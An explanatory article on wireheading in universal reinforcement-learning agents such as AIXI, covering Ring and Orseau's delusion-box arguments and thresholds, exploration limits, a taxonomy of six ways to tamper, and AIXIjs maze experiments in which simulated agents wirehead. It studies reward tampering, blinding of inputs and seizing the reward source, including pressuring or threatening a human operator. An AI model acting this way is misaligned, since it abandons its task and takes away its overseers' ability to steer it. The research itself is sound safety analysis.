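# Delusion boxes and reward-channel seizure by universal reinforcement-learning agents

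## How AIXI receives its reward

AIXI is a mathematical model of an ideal learning agent. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter developed it in the early 2000s to define what a machine would do if it could learn any environment that a computer program can describe, and plan perfectly within it. No computer can run AIXI exactly, so researchers use it as an upper limit. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin et al., 2026) calls it the best understood formal limit of machine intelligence, and *A Model-Free Universal AI* (Kim and Lee, 2026) describes it as a useful theoretical model of powerful, goal-driven AI.

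AIXI's only objective is to collect as much reward as possible. The reward is a number that reaches the agent as part of its input. In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), Ring and Orseau concluded from this that an agent that can alter its own input can give itself the maximum reward without doing anything its designers wanted. They called any mechanism that allows such alteration a "delusion box". Their argument and the later disputes about it depend on how the reward enters the model and what the agent does with it.

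### Actions, percepts and the history

*Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2003) treats the agent and its environment as two machines that take turns. In each cycle, the agent outputs an action, and the environment reads it and returns a percept. A percept consists of an ordinary observation, such as a camera image, and a reward. The history, written h, is the full sequence of actions and percepts so far. The agent remembers the whole history and has no other information when it selects its next action.

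Hutter pictures the agent and the environment as two machines that communicate through two tapes. The agent writes actions on one, and the environment writes percepts on the other. Each machine also has a private work tape that the other cannot read, so the agent never inspects the environment directly. The reward arrives on the same tape as the camera image, with no separate, protected line.

Hutter explains that AIXI has a reward because people will eventually be the environment it communicates with, and they will want to dictate what is good and what is wrong. In this model, a teacher with a reward button is part of the environment. *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Hutter, 2012) describes a hypothetical humanoid robot that runs AIXI. Its reward combines the robot's own condition, such as its battery level, with rewards and punishments from a teacher.

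Rewards may be rare. In Hutter's chess example, the agent receives a reward of 1 when it wins a game and nothing during play. An agent that maximised only its next reward would play chess badly, so AIXI maximises the sum of rewards over many future cycles.

### The universal agent

Ring and Orseau describe AIXI as one of a family of agents they call universal agents. Three components define each agent, in addition to its possible actions and percepts.

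The prior, ρ, gives every possible environment a weight before the agent has any experience. An environment is a program q that takes actions as input and outputs percepts. As the history h grows, only the programs that would have output the same percepts still count. The utility function, u(h), assigns each history a number between 0 and 1. The horizon function, w(t, k), gives the importance at time t of utility that the agent obtains at step k.

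The agent combines these components as follows. Write ha for the history h followed by the action a, and hao for the same history followed by the percept o. (Ring and Orseau use the letter o for the whole percept, reward included.) At time t the agent takes the action with the highest value:

action = argmaxₐ vₜ(ha)

The value of an action is an average over the percepts that might follow it:

vₜ(ha) = Σₒ ρ(o | ha) · vₜ(hao)

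Here ρ(o | ha) is the probability of percept o after action a. To find it, take the programs that are still consistent with the history, and work out what share of their total weight belongs to programs that output o next. Finally, the value of a history that ends in a percept is the utility at that step, multiplied by its horizon weight, plus the value of the best action available from there:

vₜ(h) = w(t, |h|) · u(h) + maxₐ vₜ(ha)

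Here |h| is the length of the history. Each value depends on values one step later, so the calculation forms a tree that alternates between choosing the best action and averaging over the percepts that could result. The tree can stop where the horizon weights fall to zero.

A reward-seeking agent is the case in which u(h) equals the latest reward, a number between 0 and 1. Ring and Orseau give this agent a simple horizon: w(t, k) is 1 as long as k − t is no greater than some constant m, and 0 after that. AIXI is a reward-seeking agent with one particular prior, ξ, which gives each program q the weight 2^−|q|, where |q| is the length of the program in bits. The weight of a history is the sum over the programs consistent with it:

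ξ(h) = Σ 2^−|q|, over all q consistent with h

A 10-bit program has a weight of 1/1,024, and each further bit halves the weight. This is a numerical version of Occam's razor, which favours the simplest theory that fits the evidence. The mathematician Ray Solomonoff arrived at the underlying idea by asking how probable a given output is when a universal computer runs a program made of random coin flips. Any particular short program is far more likely to turn up by chance than any particular long one.

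Hutter shows that predictions based on ξ converge to the true probabilities in any computable environment. An agent that predicts well will also predict well what happens when someone interferes with its reward. But the theorem covers only predictions along the path the agent actually takes, so AIXI may forever misjudge an action it never tries. Hutter notes that the theorem is not enough to prove that AIXI's behaviour converges to the best possible behaviour.

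AIXI is incomputable and so cannot be built, but Ring and Orseau argue that such agents are still relevant to machines that can be. Only incomputable agents are guaranteed to find the optimal strategy, and this guarantee is useful for discussing the theoretical limits of computable agents. It also means that if AIXI misuses its reward, a lack of intelligence cannot be the reason.

### A two-step choice

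This constructed example uses programs far shorter than any real environment would need. An agent has two steps left and counts both equally (m = 1). It can take action A or B at each step, and its percepts contain only a reward. Two programs are consistent with its history.

| Program | Length | Weight | Share of total | Reward for A | Reward for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| q₁ | 2 bits | 1/4 | 2/3 | 0.4 | 0 |
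| q₂ | 3 bits | 1/8 | 1/3 | 0.4 | 1 |

Suppose the agent begins with A. It receives 0.4 under either program, so it learns nothing and the shares don't change. At the second step, the expected reward is 0.4 for A and 1/3 for B, which is the probability of q₂ times a reward of 1. The agent takes A again, for a total of 0.8.

Now suppose the agent begins with B. With probability 2/3 it receives 0, which eliminates q₂. It then switches to A, for a total of 0.4. With probability 1/3 it receives 1, which eliminates q₁, and it repeats B for a total of 2. Its average total is 2/3 × 0.4 + 1/3 × 2, or about 0.93. The agent therefore starts with B.

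AIXI's choice between A and B depends on the horizon function. If only one step counted (m = 0), A would be better, at 0.4 against 0.33. With two steps, B is better because the information it provides is worth more than the immediate loss. AIXI has no separate rule for exploration. As Genewein and colleagues point out, maximising reward already leads it to explore whenever exploring is expected to bring enough reward later.

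### What the equations leave out

The example doesn't specify what A and B are. If the agent is a cleaning robot, A might be sweeping a familiar corridor and B trying a room it has never entered. B might instead be opening the device that issues the rewards and connecting a loose wire, which is dead under q₁ and live under q₂. The table, the value of 0.93 and the decision are the same in both cases.

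The agent's prior, utility function and horizon function depend only on histories. If two environments return the same percepts for every sequence of actions, every plan therefore has the same value in both, even if the environments differ in ways the percepts do not reveal. For a reward-seeking agent, u(h) depends only on the reward, which is one number in the last percept. Observations help the agent predict rewards but do not directly affect utility. A camera image of a filthy floor does not lower the utility if the reward that comes with it is 1.

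The equations contain no term for the designers' aim. Hutter's remark about people who dictate what is good describes how he expects them to use the model. In the value equations, the agent maximises reward, and there is no further task for the reward to give information about. Genewein and colleagues write that the reward gives the agent partial information about the task, which is a fair description from the designer's side.

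AIXI's prior could delay tampering for some time, because the simplest programs consistent with a long, tamper-free training history may well be ones in which reward comes only from doing the intended task. But the prior affects only which rewards the agent predicts. Under the same equations, the agent will tamper once it gives enough probability to an environment in which tampering yields more reward than the task does. Preventing this would require changing the utility function, for example by making it depend on something other than reward.

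### Wireheading

Wireheading means obtaining reward by interfering with its measurement or delivery instead of doing the rewarded task. The word comes from science fiction, but the idea goes back to rat experiments that Olds and Milner (1954) reported in *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area and other regions of rat brain*.

James Olds, a psychologist at McGill University in Montreal, made the discovery by accident. He wanted to study a region of the midbrain involved in sleep, but in one rat the electrode missed its target. Thompson (1999), in *James Olds*, reproduces Olds's account of what happened next. Whenever the rat went to a certain corner of its box, the experimenter sent a mild current into its brain, and the rat kept going back to that corner. The researchers then withheld food for 24 hours and placed the rat on a T-shaped platform with food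 in both arms. It would receive the current halfway down the right arm. The rat learned to go to that point, stopped there every time, and never went on to the food.

The best-known version used a lever that let the animal stimulate its own brain. After a few minutes of learning, the first rat pressed it about once every five seconds. When the experimenter switched off the current after half an hour, the rat pressed about seven more times and went to sleep. Some critics suspected that the current merely forced the animal's muscles to move. Olds countered by showing that rats would learn mazes to reach the stimulation, in essentially the same way as hungry rats do to reach food.

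Hibbard (2013), in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, considers the delusion box a precise analogy, for reward-seeking agents, to the rat experiment by Olds and his colleagues. In both cases, the agent raises its reward by using a device that bypasses whatever reward normally depends on. The analogy holds structurally but is weaker in how the agent comes to use the device. Olds and his colleagues installed the wire and the lever, and the rat learned what the lever did by pressing it. AIXI could work out the benefit of such a device from its model of the world before using it, and could plan many steps ahead to obtain one.

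### Three ways to get reward without doing the task

Discussions of wireheading often confuse three different failures. An example from Ring and Orseau helps separate them. Suppose designers want a robot to explore, and reward it for moving forward and avoiding obstacles. The robot will soon discover that turning in circles is optimal. This failure is a misspecified reward. The designers' rule is wrong, but the scoring computer applies it correctly and the robot receives exactly the score that the computer issues.

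The same robot might instead rewrite its input, which is what the delusion box represents. If the computer issues a score of 0, the robot changes the signal on the way so that it receives a 1.

The robot might instead seize the source of the reward by reprogramming the scoring computer or putting pressure on the person who runs it. The reward would then reach the robot unaltered, but whoever or whatever issues it would no longer follow the designers' rule.

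| Failure | Does the issued reward follow the designers' rule? | Does the agent receive the reward as issued? |
|---|---|---|
| Misspecified reward | Yes | Yes |
| Rewriting the input | Yes | No |
| Seizing the source | No | Yes |

Wireheading covers rewriting and seizure, but not the robot that turns in circles, because that robot's reward system works as designed. A better reward rule would stop the circling but would not protect the cable or the operator from a robot that can reach them. Securing the cable would not stop the circling, because the robot would still receive points for it.

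The line between rewriting and seizure is less sharp in practice, for instance when an agent takes over a cable between the scoring computer and its own body. Ring and Orseau do not hold to it strictly. They present the delusion box as an abstraction for real-world shortcuts, and the shortcut they mention is reprogramming the hardware that hands out the reward, which counts as seizure in the table. Hutter does separate the two in his 2012 article. He asks whether AIXI would take "drugs", meaning hack its reward system, and answers that it probably would not, since death would leave it with little reward in the long run, though he refers readers to Ring and Orseau on this point. He lists manipulating or threatening the teacher separately, and gives no reason why AIXI would refrain from that.

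## The delusion box and the reward-seeking agent

Ring and Orseau model the rewriting of input by dividing the environment into two parts. The inner environment is the ordinary world, including whatever issues the reward. The delusion box stands between that world and the agent, and every percept passes through it. One time step goes as follows:

1. The agent outputs an action with two parts, aₜ = ⟨dₜ, aᵉₜ⟩. The first part, dₜ, is a program for the box. The second part, aᵉₜ, is an ordinary action, such as turning a wheel.
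2. The inner environment reads aᵉₜ and outputs a percept, oᵉₜ.
3. The box runs dₜ on that percept, and the agent receives the result, oₜ = dₜ(oᵉₜ).

The box initially runs the identity function, which returns its input unchanged. An agent that does not modify the box therefore receives exactly what the inner environment produces.

Suppose a cleaning robot's camera shows a dirty floor, and the scoring computer issues a reward of 0.2. With the identity function in the box, the robot receives the image and the 0.2. It could instead send the box a program that sets the reward to 1 and copies everything else, and it would then receive the same image with a reward of 1. Ring and Orseau compare this to human drug use, except that the agent keeps its capacity to reason and to receive information from the world.

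The model makes the box easy to use. The agent can send a program and an ordinary action in the same step, so using the box takes no time away from other activity. The inner environment cannot access the program, so nobody outside the box can respond to it directly. At this stage, Ring and Orseau also assume that the agent is immortal, so using the box cannot endanger its survival.

The agent does not know in advance that its actions have two parts. The inner environment and the box together form a computable environment, and the prior already gives some weight to such programs, so the value equations need no change. P(DB), the agent's probability that a delusion box exists, is the share of the remaining weight on programs with a box.

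### Statement 1 and its threshold

Ring and Orseau's Statement 1 is that the reward-seeking agent will use the delusion box to maximise its utility. Their argument compares a pessimistic estimate of the value of using the box with an optimistic estimate of the value of leaving it alone. For simplicity, these values are given here as averages per step, so the highest possible value is 1. The average honest reward, r̄, is the reward per step that the agent expects if a box exists and the agent doesn't use it.

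Suppose first that the agent programs the box to produce a constant reward of 1. If the box exists, the agent receives 1 at every step. If there is no box, the worst possible outcome is a reward of 0 throughout. Using the box is therefore worth at least:

P(DB) · 1 + (1 − P(DB)) · 0 = P(DB)

Now suppose the agent doesn't use the box. If the box exists, the agent receives r̄ on average. If there is no box, the best possible outcome is a reward of 1 throughout. Not using the box is therefore worth at most:

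P(DB) · r̄ + (1 − P(DB)) · 1 = 1 − P(DB)(1 − r̄)

The agent must prefer the box once the lowest possible value of using it exceeds the highest possible value of not using it:

P(DB) > 1 − P(DB)(1 − r̄)

P(DB)(2 − r̄) > 1

P(DB) > 1/(2 − r̄)

This threshold is sufficient but not necessary. Ring and Orseau write that the agent uses the box "no later than" this point, and it may well do so earlier, because both estimates are biased against the box. The last column of the table below makes the less extreme assumption that honest work yields r̄ whether or not a box exists, while a failed attempt to use a box still yields nothing. Using the box then has value P(DB) and not using it has value r̄, so the agent uses the box as soon as P(DB) exceeds r̄.

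| Average honest reward, r̄ | P(DB) that guarantees use, 1/(2 − r̄) | P(DB) needed under the less extreme assumption |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.667 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.909 | 0.9 |

The threshold could be even lower. If the program has no effect in an environment without a box, a failed attempt loses the agent no reward, and any probability above zero is enough.

The threshold rises as the agent receives more reward without the box. At r̄ = 1 the threshold is also 1, which P(DB) cannot exceed. An agent that already receives the maximum reward has nothing to gain from the box. The argument therefore matters most for tasks at which the agent sometimes fails, or for which full reward is rare.

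Hibbard (2012), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, points out that the argument works for any prior ρ, not only AIXI's, because it uses the value equations and not how the agent calculates probabilities. He finds that it also applies to an agent that replaces its weighted collection of programs with the single most probable model of its environment. A different way of learning about the world would therefore not remove the incentive, as long as the agent still came to give the box enough probability.

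### When the box takes time to reach

In Ring and Orseau's model, the agent can always use the box. A real agent might first have to find the right cable or work out how to open a casing, and it might receive no reward in the meantime. Whether the effort is worthwhile depends on the horizon function.

In this constructed example, the agent receives a reward of 0.5 per step for honest work. Reaching the delusion box takes three steps without reward, after which the agent receives a reward of 1 per step. The agent is certain that the box exists.

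| Steps the agent counts | Total from honest work | Total from going to the box |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 1 |
| 6 | 3 | 3 |
| 10 | 5 | 7 |
| 100 | 50 | 97 |

With a horizon of four steps, the agent keeps working, because reaching the box would take three steps and leave only one to benefit from it. With a horizon of ten steps, it goes to the box immediately, since working for one more step first would lower its total reward from 7 to 6.5.

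In general, if the box takes c unrewarded steps to reach, the agent goes there when it counts rewards over more than c/(1 − r̄) steps, where r̄ is the average reward per step from honest work. Here the threshold is six steps. If honest work gave a reward of 0.9 per step instead of 0.5, the same three-step journey would be worthwhile only for an agent that counted rewards over more than 30 steps.

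Now suppose the agent isn't certain that the box exists and assigns this probability P(DB). If it arrives and finds no box, it can return to honest work immediately. With a horizon of ten steps, the journey has an expected total reward of 7 · P(DB) + 3.5 · (1 − P(DB)). This exceeds the 5 from honest work when P(DB) is above 3/7, or about 0.43. With a horizon of 100 steps, the threshold falls to about 0.03, so the journey can be worth making, despite three steps without reward, even when the box probably doesn't exist.

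A short horizon could therefore keep an agent from seeking a delusion box that is hard to reach, but it would also keep the agent from pursuing legitimate tasks whose reward comes late, as in Hutter's chess example.

### What the argument assumes

Ring and Orseau call their results "statements" and "arguments" rather than theorems and proofs, although they give proofs where they can. Hibbard likewise describes their argument that the agent will use the box as formally written but not a complete proof. The algebra behind the threshold is sound, so any weakness is in its assumptions about what the agent knows.

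The lower estimate, P(DB), holds only if a single program produces a reward of 1 in every kind of box the agent considers possible. If different boxes needed different programs, the agent would have to use the probability of a box that responds to the program it has chosen, which could be much lower than P(DB). The agent could find the right program by experimenting, but only if it was willing to do so.

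Ring and Orseau state the other assumption in a footnote, where they suppose that the agent has already explored its environment and that P(DB) is "as high as needed" as a result. Statement 1 therefore describes what the agent will do if it comes to assign the box enough probability, and leaves open whether it will.

### AIXI can stop exploring

Orseau (2010) had already published a result that casts doubt on this assumption. *Optimality Issues of Universal Greedy Agents with Static Priors* proved that AIXI can be suboptimal in a certain sense, and extended the result to agents with infinite horizons and to any fixed prior. In *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, Lattimore and Hutter (2011) explain that the key idea of the proof is that AIXI eventually stops exploring. They call this somewhat surprising because researchers normally assume that such agents balance exploration and reward in a principled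 way.

AIXI explores only as long as it expects exploring to increase its reward. Each disappointing trial of an action can lower the probability that the next one will go better. At some point another trial is no longer worthwhile, and AIXI stops without learning whether the action would have started to yield more reward later.

Lattimore and Hutter use an environment that closely resembles the box with a set-up cost. The agent can choose "up", which gives a reward of 1/2, or "down", which at first gives none. If the agent chooses "down" enough times in a row, it begins to give a reward of 1 and continues to do so. An agent that has settled on "up" receives the same percepts as it would in a world where "down" never gives a reward. Its average reward is at most 1/2 per step, while an agent that switched permanently to "down" would achieve a value of at least 3/4, even counting the unrewarded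 steps.

An agent that keeps making long runs of "down" keeps losing reward in the world where "down" is never rewarded, but an agent that stops misses the higher reward in the world where it is. Lattimore and Hutter use this to prove that, for any computable discount function, no agent can eventually play optimally in every deterministic computable environment. An agent that has given up on long runs of unrewarded actions will not find a delusion box that lies at the end of one.

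A prior can also prevent exploration from the outset. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) starts with any computable policy, a rule that selects an action for every history, and constructs a "dogmatic prior" for it. This prior assigns a large weight to an environment that behaves normally while the agent follows the policy but gives zero reward forever once the agent departs from it. Because the agent never departs from the policy, it never gets evidence against this prediction.

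The policy could be to do the assigned task and leave the delusion box alone. AIXI would then follow it as long as it expected the task to yield more reward than some small number ε, which the prior's designer can choose. With ε = 0.01, AIXI would value any departure from the policy at less than 0.01, even if the box would actually give a reward of 1 at every step. So some versions of AIXI never use an available delusion box, even though they plan perfectly according to their own beliefs.

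This is a weak basis for safety. Leike and Hutter consider such priors unnatural. The length of a program depends on the reference machine that runs it, and a dogmatic prior requires a machine chosen to favour the punishing environment. The construction also works for any computable policy, so a different dogmatic prior could make AIXI follow a policy of using the box.

Aslanides (2016), in *AIXIJS*, simulated a dogmatic prior in a small maze. The agent assigned a high probability to traps on the neighbouring squares. It would lose 5 points per step forever if it fell into a trap, but only 1 point per step while it waited. The maze contained no traps, but the agent stayed in its corner for the entire run and collected no positive reward. Such an agent would never reach a delusion box, but it would also fail to do its task.

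Designers who want a useful agent therefore have a reason to make it explore more. Leike and Hutter note that adding an exploration component can help, but one such design sometimes has to take actions that, by its own estimate, are probably very damaging or dangerous. Lattimore and Hutter construct an agent that explores enough to come close to the best possible value, on average over time, in every deterministic computable environment. Their construction works only for some ways of discounting future reward.

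If a box that can supply a reward of 1 is always within reach, the best possible value is also 1, so an agent with that guarantee must come to receive rewards close to 1 almost all the time. If honest work yields clearly less than that, the agent can do so only by using the box. This agent's exploration makes it unnecessary to assume that P(DB) is high enough. The guarantee does not extend to AIXI, and Lattimore and Hutter also prove that no computable agent can have it. But it suggests that AIXI's failure to explore is a poor reason to dismiss Statement 1, since correcting the failure makes the agent more likely to find the box.

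### Six ways to tamper

The delusion box combines many possible kinds of interference in one device. Majha, Sarkar and Zagami (2019) separate them in *Categorizing Wireheading in Partially Embedded Agents*. They begin with AIXI, whose actions affect only the state of the outside world. They then let the agent's actions change parts of the agent itself, such as its reward function. This gives six things the agent could alter.

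| What the agent alters | Result | When the agent gains |
|---|---|---|
| Reward signal | Every reward arrives as the maximum | Whenever it can reach the signal |
| Reward function | Every state of the world earns the maximum | Whenever it can reach the function |
| Observation signal | The agent keeps receiving the best-paid observation | When reward depends on observations |
| Observation function | Every state of the world produces the best-paid observation | When reward depends on observations |
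| Belief | The agent's memory contains the best-paid belief | When reward depends on beliefs |
| Belief-updating rule | Every observation supports the best-paid belief | When reward depends on beliefs |

AIXI receives its reward alongside its observation, and the reward does not have to depend on the observation. Such an agent gains by changing the reward signal but has no direct reason to falsify its camera image. Goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents have to replace their observations to make a similar gain, because their utility depends on those observations. The last two rows become relevant if designers adopt Hibbard's proposal to calculate utility from the agent's model of the world.

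*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) puts the delusion box in a different position, with a hypothetical highly capable AI that builds the box around both itself and its reward function. This gives the AI complete control over the information the reward function uses. A simpler example is a self-driving car that discovers a bug in its GPS receiver that makes it appear to have reached its destination. The reward function works correctly but receives a false location, so the car stops driving.

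In Ring and Orseau's model, the agent can leave the scoring alone and change the number afterwards. Comparing the rewards issued with the rewards received would reveal that change, but it would show nothing wrong with the car.

Majha and colleagues also propose a behavioural definition of vulnerability to wireheading. They compare the policies of an agent that can affect only the outside world with those of an agent that can also act on its own parts. Roughly, the agent is vulnerable if this extra ability changes its set of policies, and strongly vulnerable if the two sets have nothing in common. They acknowledge that the definition may be too broad, because an agent that improved the way it collected observations could count as wireheading even if its designers welcomed the improvement.

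### Demonstrations in simulated mazes

Aslanides tested the prediction about reward-seeking agents with AIXIjs, a program that runs approximations of AIXI and related agents in a web browser. Its standard environment is a maze on a 10 × 10 grid. The agent has to find a dispenser, which is on one square and gives 100 points with probability 0.75 at each step. The agent loses 1 point each time it moves between squares.

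The agent can't calculate every possible future, so it samples some of them using Monte Carlo tree search. In a typical experiment, it simulates 600 possible futures, each up to six steps long, and uses them to estimate which action is best.

For the wireheading demonstration, Aslanides added a blue square to a similar maze. An agent that visits the square can modify its own sensors so that every later percept contains a reward of about 10¹⁶, the largest whole number that JavaScript can handle safely. The agent searched for the dispenser as usual until the blue square came within its six-step planning horizon, then went straight to the square. After that, every action produced the same enormous reward, and the agent no longer tried to do anything useful.

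Majha and colleagues extended the demonstration with the same software. On grids from 7 × 7 to 20 × 20, they tested Aslanides's original blue square, which changes the reward signal, and three new versions. These four squares correspond to the first four rows of the table above. One new square changed the reward function so that every state earned the maximum reward. The other two made the agent observe dispensers everywhere, either by replacing its observations or by altering the function that produces them. They did not test the two kinds of interference with beliefs. The agent chose to wirehead with all four squares.

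Majha and colleagues' agents did not always notice the opportunity to wirehead, because they had limited computing power. When the planner had a long enough horizon, they wireheaded consistently. This fits the set-up-cost example, in which the box is worthwhile only to an agent that looks far enough ahead, and Aslanides's demonstration, in which the agent ignored the blue square until it was six steps away.

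The experiments show that the conclusion doesn't require an incomputable agent. A simple program that samples possible futures behaves as predicted once it has a suitable model of its environment. Majha and colleagues say that their results experimentally confirm theoretical predictions, and that the AIXIjs demonstration was the only earlier example they knew of.

But the experiments don't test whether an agent would discover a delusion box. In the mazes that Majha and colleagues describe, the agent knows the position of every square except the dispenser from the start, so it doesn't have to learn that a wireheading square exists. The experiments therefore share the assumption in Ring and Orseau's footnote that the agent already gives the box a high probability.

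The experiments with the original blue square are also weak evidence about the threshold, because the square's reward is about 100 trillion times as large as one from the dispenser. Even a one-in-a-trillion chance of receiving it once would be worth about 10,000 points, while six steps at the dispenser could yield at most 600. In Ring and Orseau's argument, no reward can exceed 1, so the agent has to weigh the box against honest work that might earn nearly as much. A closer test would give the agent an uncertain box and vary the honest reward to see when its behaviour changed.

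An unexplained result from a separate AIXIjs experiment is also a reason for caution about the software. Aslanides found that two agents designed to seek unpredictable percepts collected more reward than the approximation of AIXI, which he had expected to do at least as well as any comparable agent. He considered a programming error that affected only reward-seeking agents, but thought this implausible. The result doesn't directly undermine the wireheading demonstrations, because the difference in reward there is so large, but it makes AIXIjs less suitable for measuring exactly when an agent would switch to the box.

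*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) notes that researchers can easily attach a delusion box to any reinforcement-learning environment, but argues that more realistic environments, in which the box arises naturally, would be more valuable. In a sufficiently detailed physics simulation, for example, an agent might be able to distort its own perception by altering the light waves around it. The agent would then have to discover for itself that ordinary actions could do this, which neither maze experiment required.

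## Goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents

A designer might respond to Statement 1, that a reward-seeking agent will use the delusion box, by removing the reward so that the agent has none to fake. Ring and Orseau argue that two agents without a reward will still use the box. The goal-seeking agent has a fixed goal to reach, and the prediction-seeking agent tries to predict its own inputs. Both use the same value equations as the reward-seeking agent with a different utility function, but that function still depends only on what the agent receives.

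### A goal that observations can satisfy

The goal-seeking agent has a test, g, which reads all the observations so far and returns 1 at the step when they satisfy the goal, and 0 otherwise:

u(h) = g(o₁, …, oₜ)

For a cleaning robot, the test might require three consecutive camera images of a clean floor. The test depends only on the images, so a goal defined on the state of the world would need a different kind of utility function. The agent can reach its goal at most once. Its horizon weights are w(t, k) = 2^(t−k), so each step of delay halves the value of success.

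Statement 2 is that this agent will also use the delusion box. Let o⁺ be the shortest string of observations that would satisfy the goal from now on, and |o⁺| its length. The agent can find o⁺ by checking strings against its own test, and can then program the box to output it. If the box exists, the agent reaches its goal after |o⁺| steps. If there is no box, the worst outcome is that it never does. Using the box is therefore worth at least:

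P(DB) · 2^(−|o⁺|)

Now let l be the number of actions the agent needs to reach the goal honestly. This cannot be less than |o⁺|, because each action brings only one observation and the honest observations have to pass the same test. Not using the box is worth at most 2^(−l), whether or not a box exists. The agent must therefore prefer the box once:

P(DB) · 2^(−|o⁺|) > 2^(−l)

P(DB) > 2^(|o⁺| − l)

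If the robot needs three clean images and honest cleaning takes ten actions, the threshold is 2^(−7), or about 0.008. A robot that considers a box only 1% likely will already try to use it. The threshold depends only on how many steps the box saves:

| Steps the box saves | P(DB) that guarantees use |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.125 |
| 7 | 0.008 |
| 20 | 0.000001 |

In the first row, |o⁺| equals l. Suppose the test requires an image of each of the ten stages of cleaning. The box must then also output ten images, so it saves no time, and P(DB) cannot exceed the threshold of 1. Even if the agent is certain that the box exists, the two plans tie, and the model breaks ties by a fixed ordering of the actions.

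Designers could try to use this by demanding evidence of every stage of the work. However, the estimate assumes that honest work always succeeds. If honest cleaning succeeds only half the time, its value halves, and the threshold falls from 1 to 0.5 even though the box saves no steps.

The thresholds in the table are very low mostly because the horizon weights halve the value of success with each step of delay. If each step reduced it by 1% instead, saving seven steps would give a threshold of 0.99⁷, or about 0.93, rather than 0.008. A more patient agent could therefore need much stronger evidence of a box.

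After the box has output o⁺, the agent can gain no more utility, so every later action, including cleaning the floor, has a value of 0.

### How many errors a predictor makes

The prediction-seeking agent has utility 1 at each step at which it correctly predicts its next percept, and 0 otherwise. Its horizon function is the same as the reward-seeking agent's. By a fixed rule, it always predicts the percept with the highest probability under the prior ρ, given the history. The agent cannot choose a better prediction, so it can raise its score only by choosing actions that lead to percepts the rule predicts correctly. Ring and Orseau also define a version of the agent that knows its true environment when it plans. This version still uses ρ to make its predictions, so it can foresee a percept and still score 0 because the rule predicts a different one.

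Statement 3 is that the prediction-seeking agent will use the delusion box. The argument relies on a limit to the number of errors, for which Ring and Orseau cite Hutter (2007), in *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation*. In an environment q, a predictor makes about −log ρ(q) errors, with the logarithm in base 2. The reasoning goes as follows:

1. Before any experience, the weights of all the programs add up to at most 1.
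2. The predictor names the percept that has the most weight behind it. If a different percept arrives, the programs that output this percept had at most half of the remaining weight, or the predictor would have named it.
3. All the other programs drop out, so each error leaves at most half of the weight.
4. The true program q never drops out, so the remaining weight never falls below ρ(q).

After n errors, the remaining weight is at most 2^(−n) and at least ρ(q), so there can be at most −log₂ ρ(q) errors. Hutter proves a related limit that also counts partial failures. The amounts by which the predictor's probability for each actual symbol fell short of 1 add up to at most −ln ρ(q). His theorem concerns sequences without actions, but the halving argument also works for an agent, because every program reads the same actions.

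In this constructed example, the programs that contain a delusion box have a combined prior weight of 2^(−20). The true program is one of them, but its weight is only 2^(−1000) because it also has to describe the whole inner environment. The agent could make up to 1,000 errors while learning the true program. By Ring and Orseau's argument, it would make about 20 if it learned only that there is a box. It can then program the box to output endless zeros, which it predicts perfectly, so it avoids up to 980 errors by never learning the inner environment.

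### Gaps in the prediction argument

The argument for Statement 3 is looser than the one for Statement 2. The limit on errors applies to a single true program, whose weight never falls, whereas the combined weight of the programs with a box falls as experience rules some of them out. If the agent watches the inner environment and makes 20 errors about camera images, those errors could eliminate programs with and without a box at the same rate, leaving the agent no closer to believing that a box exists.

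This gap closes once the agent is using the box. While the box outputs zeros, every program with such a box predicts zeros, so none of them drops out. The halving argument then applies to the whole group and allows at most 20 errors. It doesn't show that the agent will start using the box.

Ring and Orseau also write that the agent will "immediately" program the box once programs with a box hold more than half of the remaining weight. This doesn't follow if the agent already predicts well. If the probability of a box is 0.51, trying it guarantees an expected score of only 0.51 per step, while an agent that is right 90% of the time can expect 0.9 from leaving the box alone. The calculation behind Statement 1 applies here if the agent's honest accuracy replaces its average honest reward. With an accuracy of 0.9, the agent is guaranteed to use the box only when the probability of a box is above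 1/(2 − 0.9), or about 0.91. The threshold of one half is correct for an agent whose honest predictions always fail.

The agent may also gain less from the delusion box as it learns. *Optimality of Universal Bayesian Sequence Prediction for General Loss and Alphabet* shows that a universal predictor makes only a finite number of errors in a deterministic environment. An agent that has already made its 1,000 errors can predict the inner environment perfectly, so the box cannot improve its predictions. Statement 3 therefore applies most clearly to an agent that discovers the box before it understands the rest of the world.

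This way out fails if the inner environment is random. If it includes a fair coin toss at every step, the agent will get half of its predictions wrong however long it learns, so the box would always be worth an extra half point per step. Random noise in a real camera's image has a similar effect, because it makes predicting every pixel almost impossible.

### Which agents go blind

All three agents use the delusion box, but the reward-seeking agent loses less information by doing so. It can fake its reward and leave its observations unaltered, while the goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents have to replace their observations.

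| Agent | What it has to replace | For how long | What it can still see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward-seeking | The reward | Every step | Every observation |
| Goal-seeking | Whatever its test reads | Until the test is satisfied | Anything the test ignores |
| Prediction-seeking | Anything it might predict wrongly | Every step | Only what it already expects |

How much true sensory information the goal-seeking agent loses depends on its goal. If the goal test uses only one gauge, the agent can fake that gauge's reading and leave the camera image alone. If the test uses the whole image, the agent has to replace all of it, though it could restore its sight after reaching the goal.

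The prediction-seeking agent can learn something new only from inputs it might predict wrongly. To predict perfectly, it must therefore stop learning about the world.

Ring and Orseau think that the goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents, which blind themselves, resemble human drug users more than the reward-seeking agent does. The agents lose no utility by being blind, as long as they are immortal. Blindness is worse for the designers, because a blind agent cannot respond to anything in the inner environment. A reward-seeking agent could still respond, although it would have no reward-based reason to do its task.

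### The dark-room problem

Neuroscientists and philosophers have debated a similar problem in theories of the brain. The neuroscientist Karl Friston's free-energy principle holds that all organisms act to minimise surprise, which is how improbable their sensations are under their own model of the world. Critics object that such an organism should find a dark, unchanging room and stay there, which most animals do not do. *Free-Energy Minimization and the Dark-Room Problem* (Friston, Thornton and Clark, 2012) discusses the objection as a three-way conversation.

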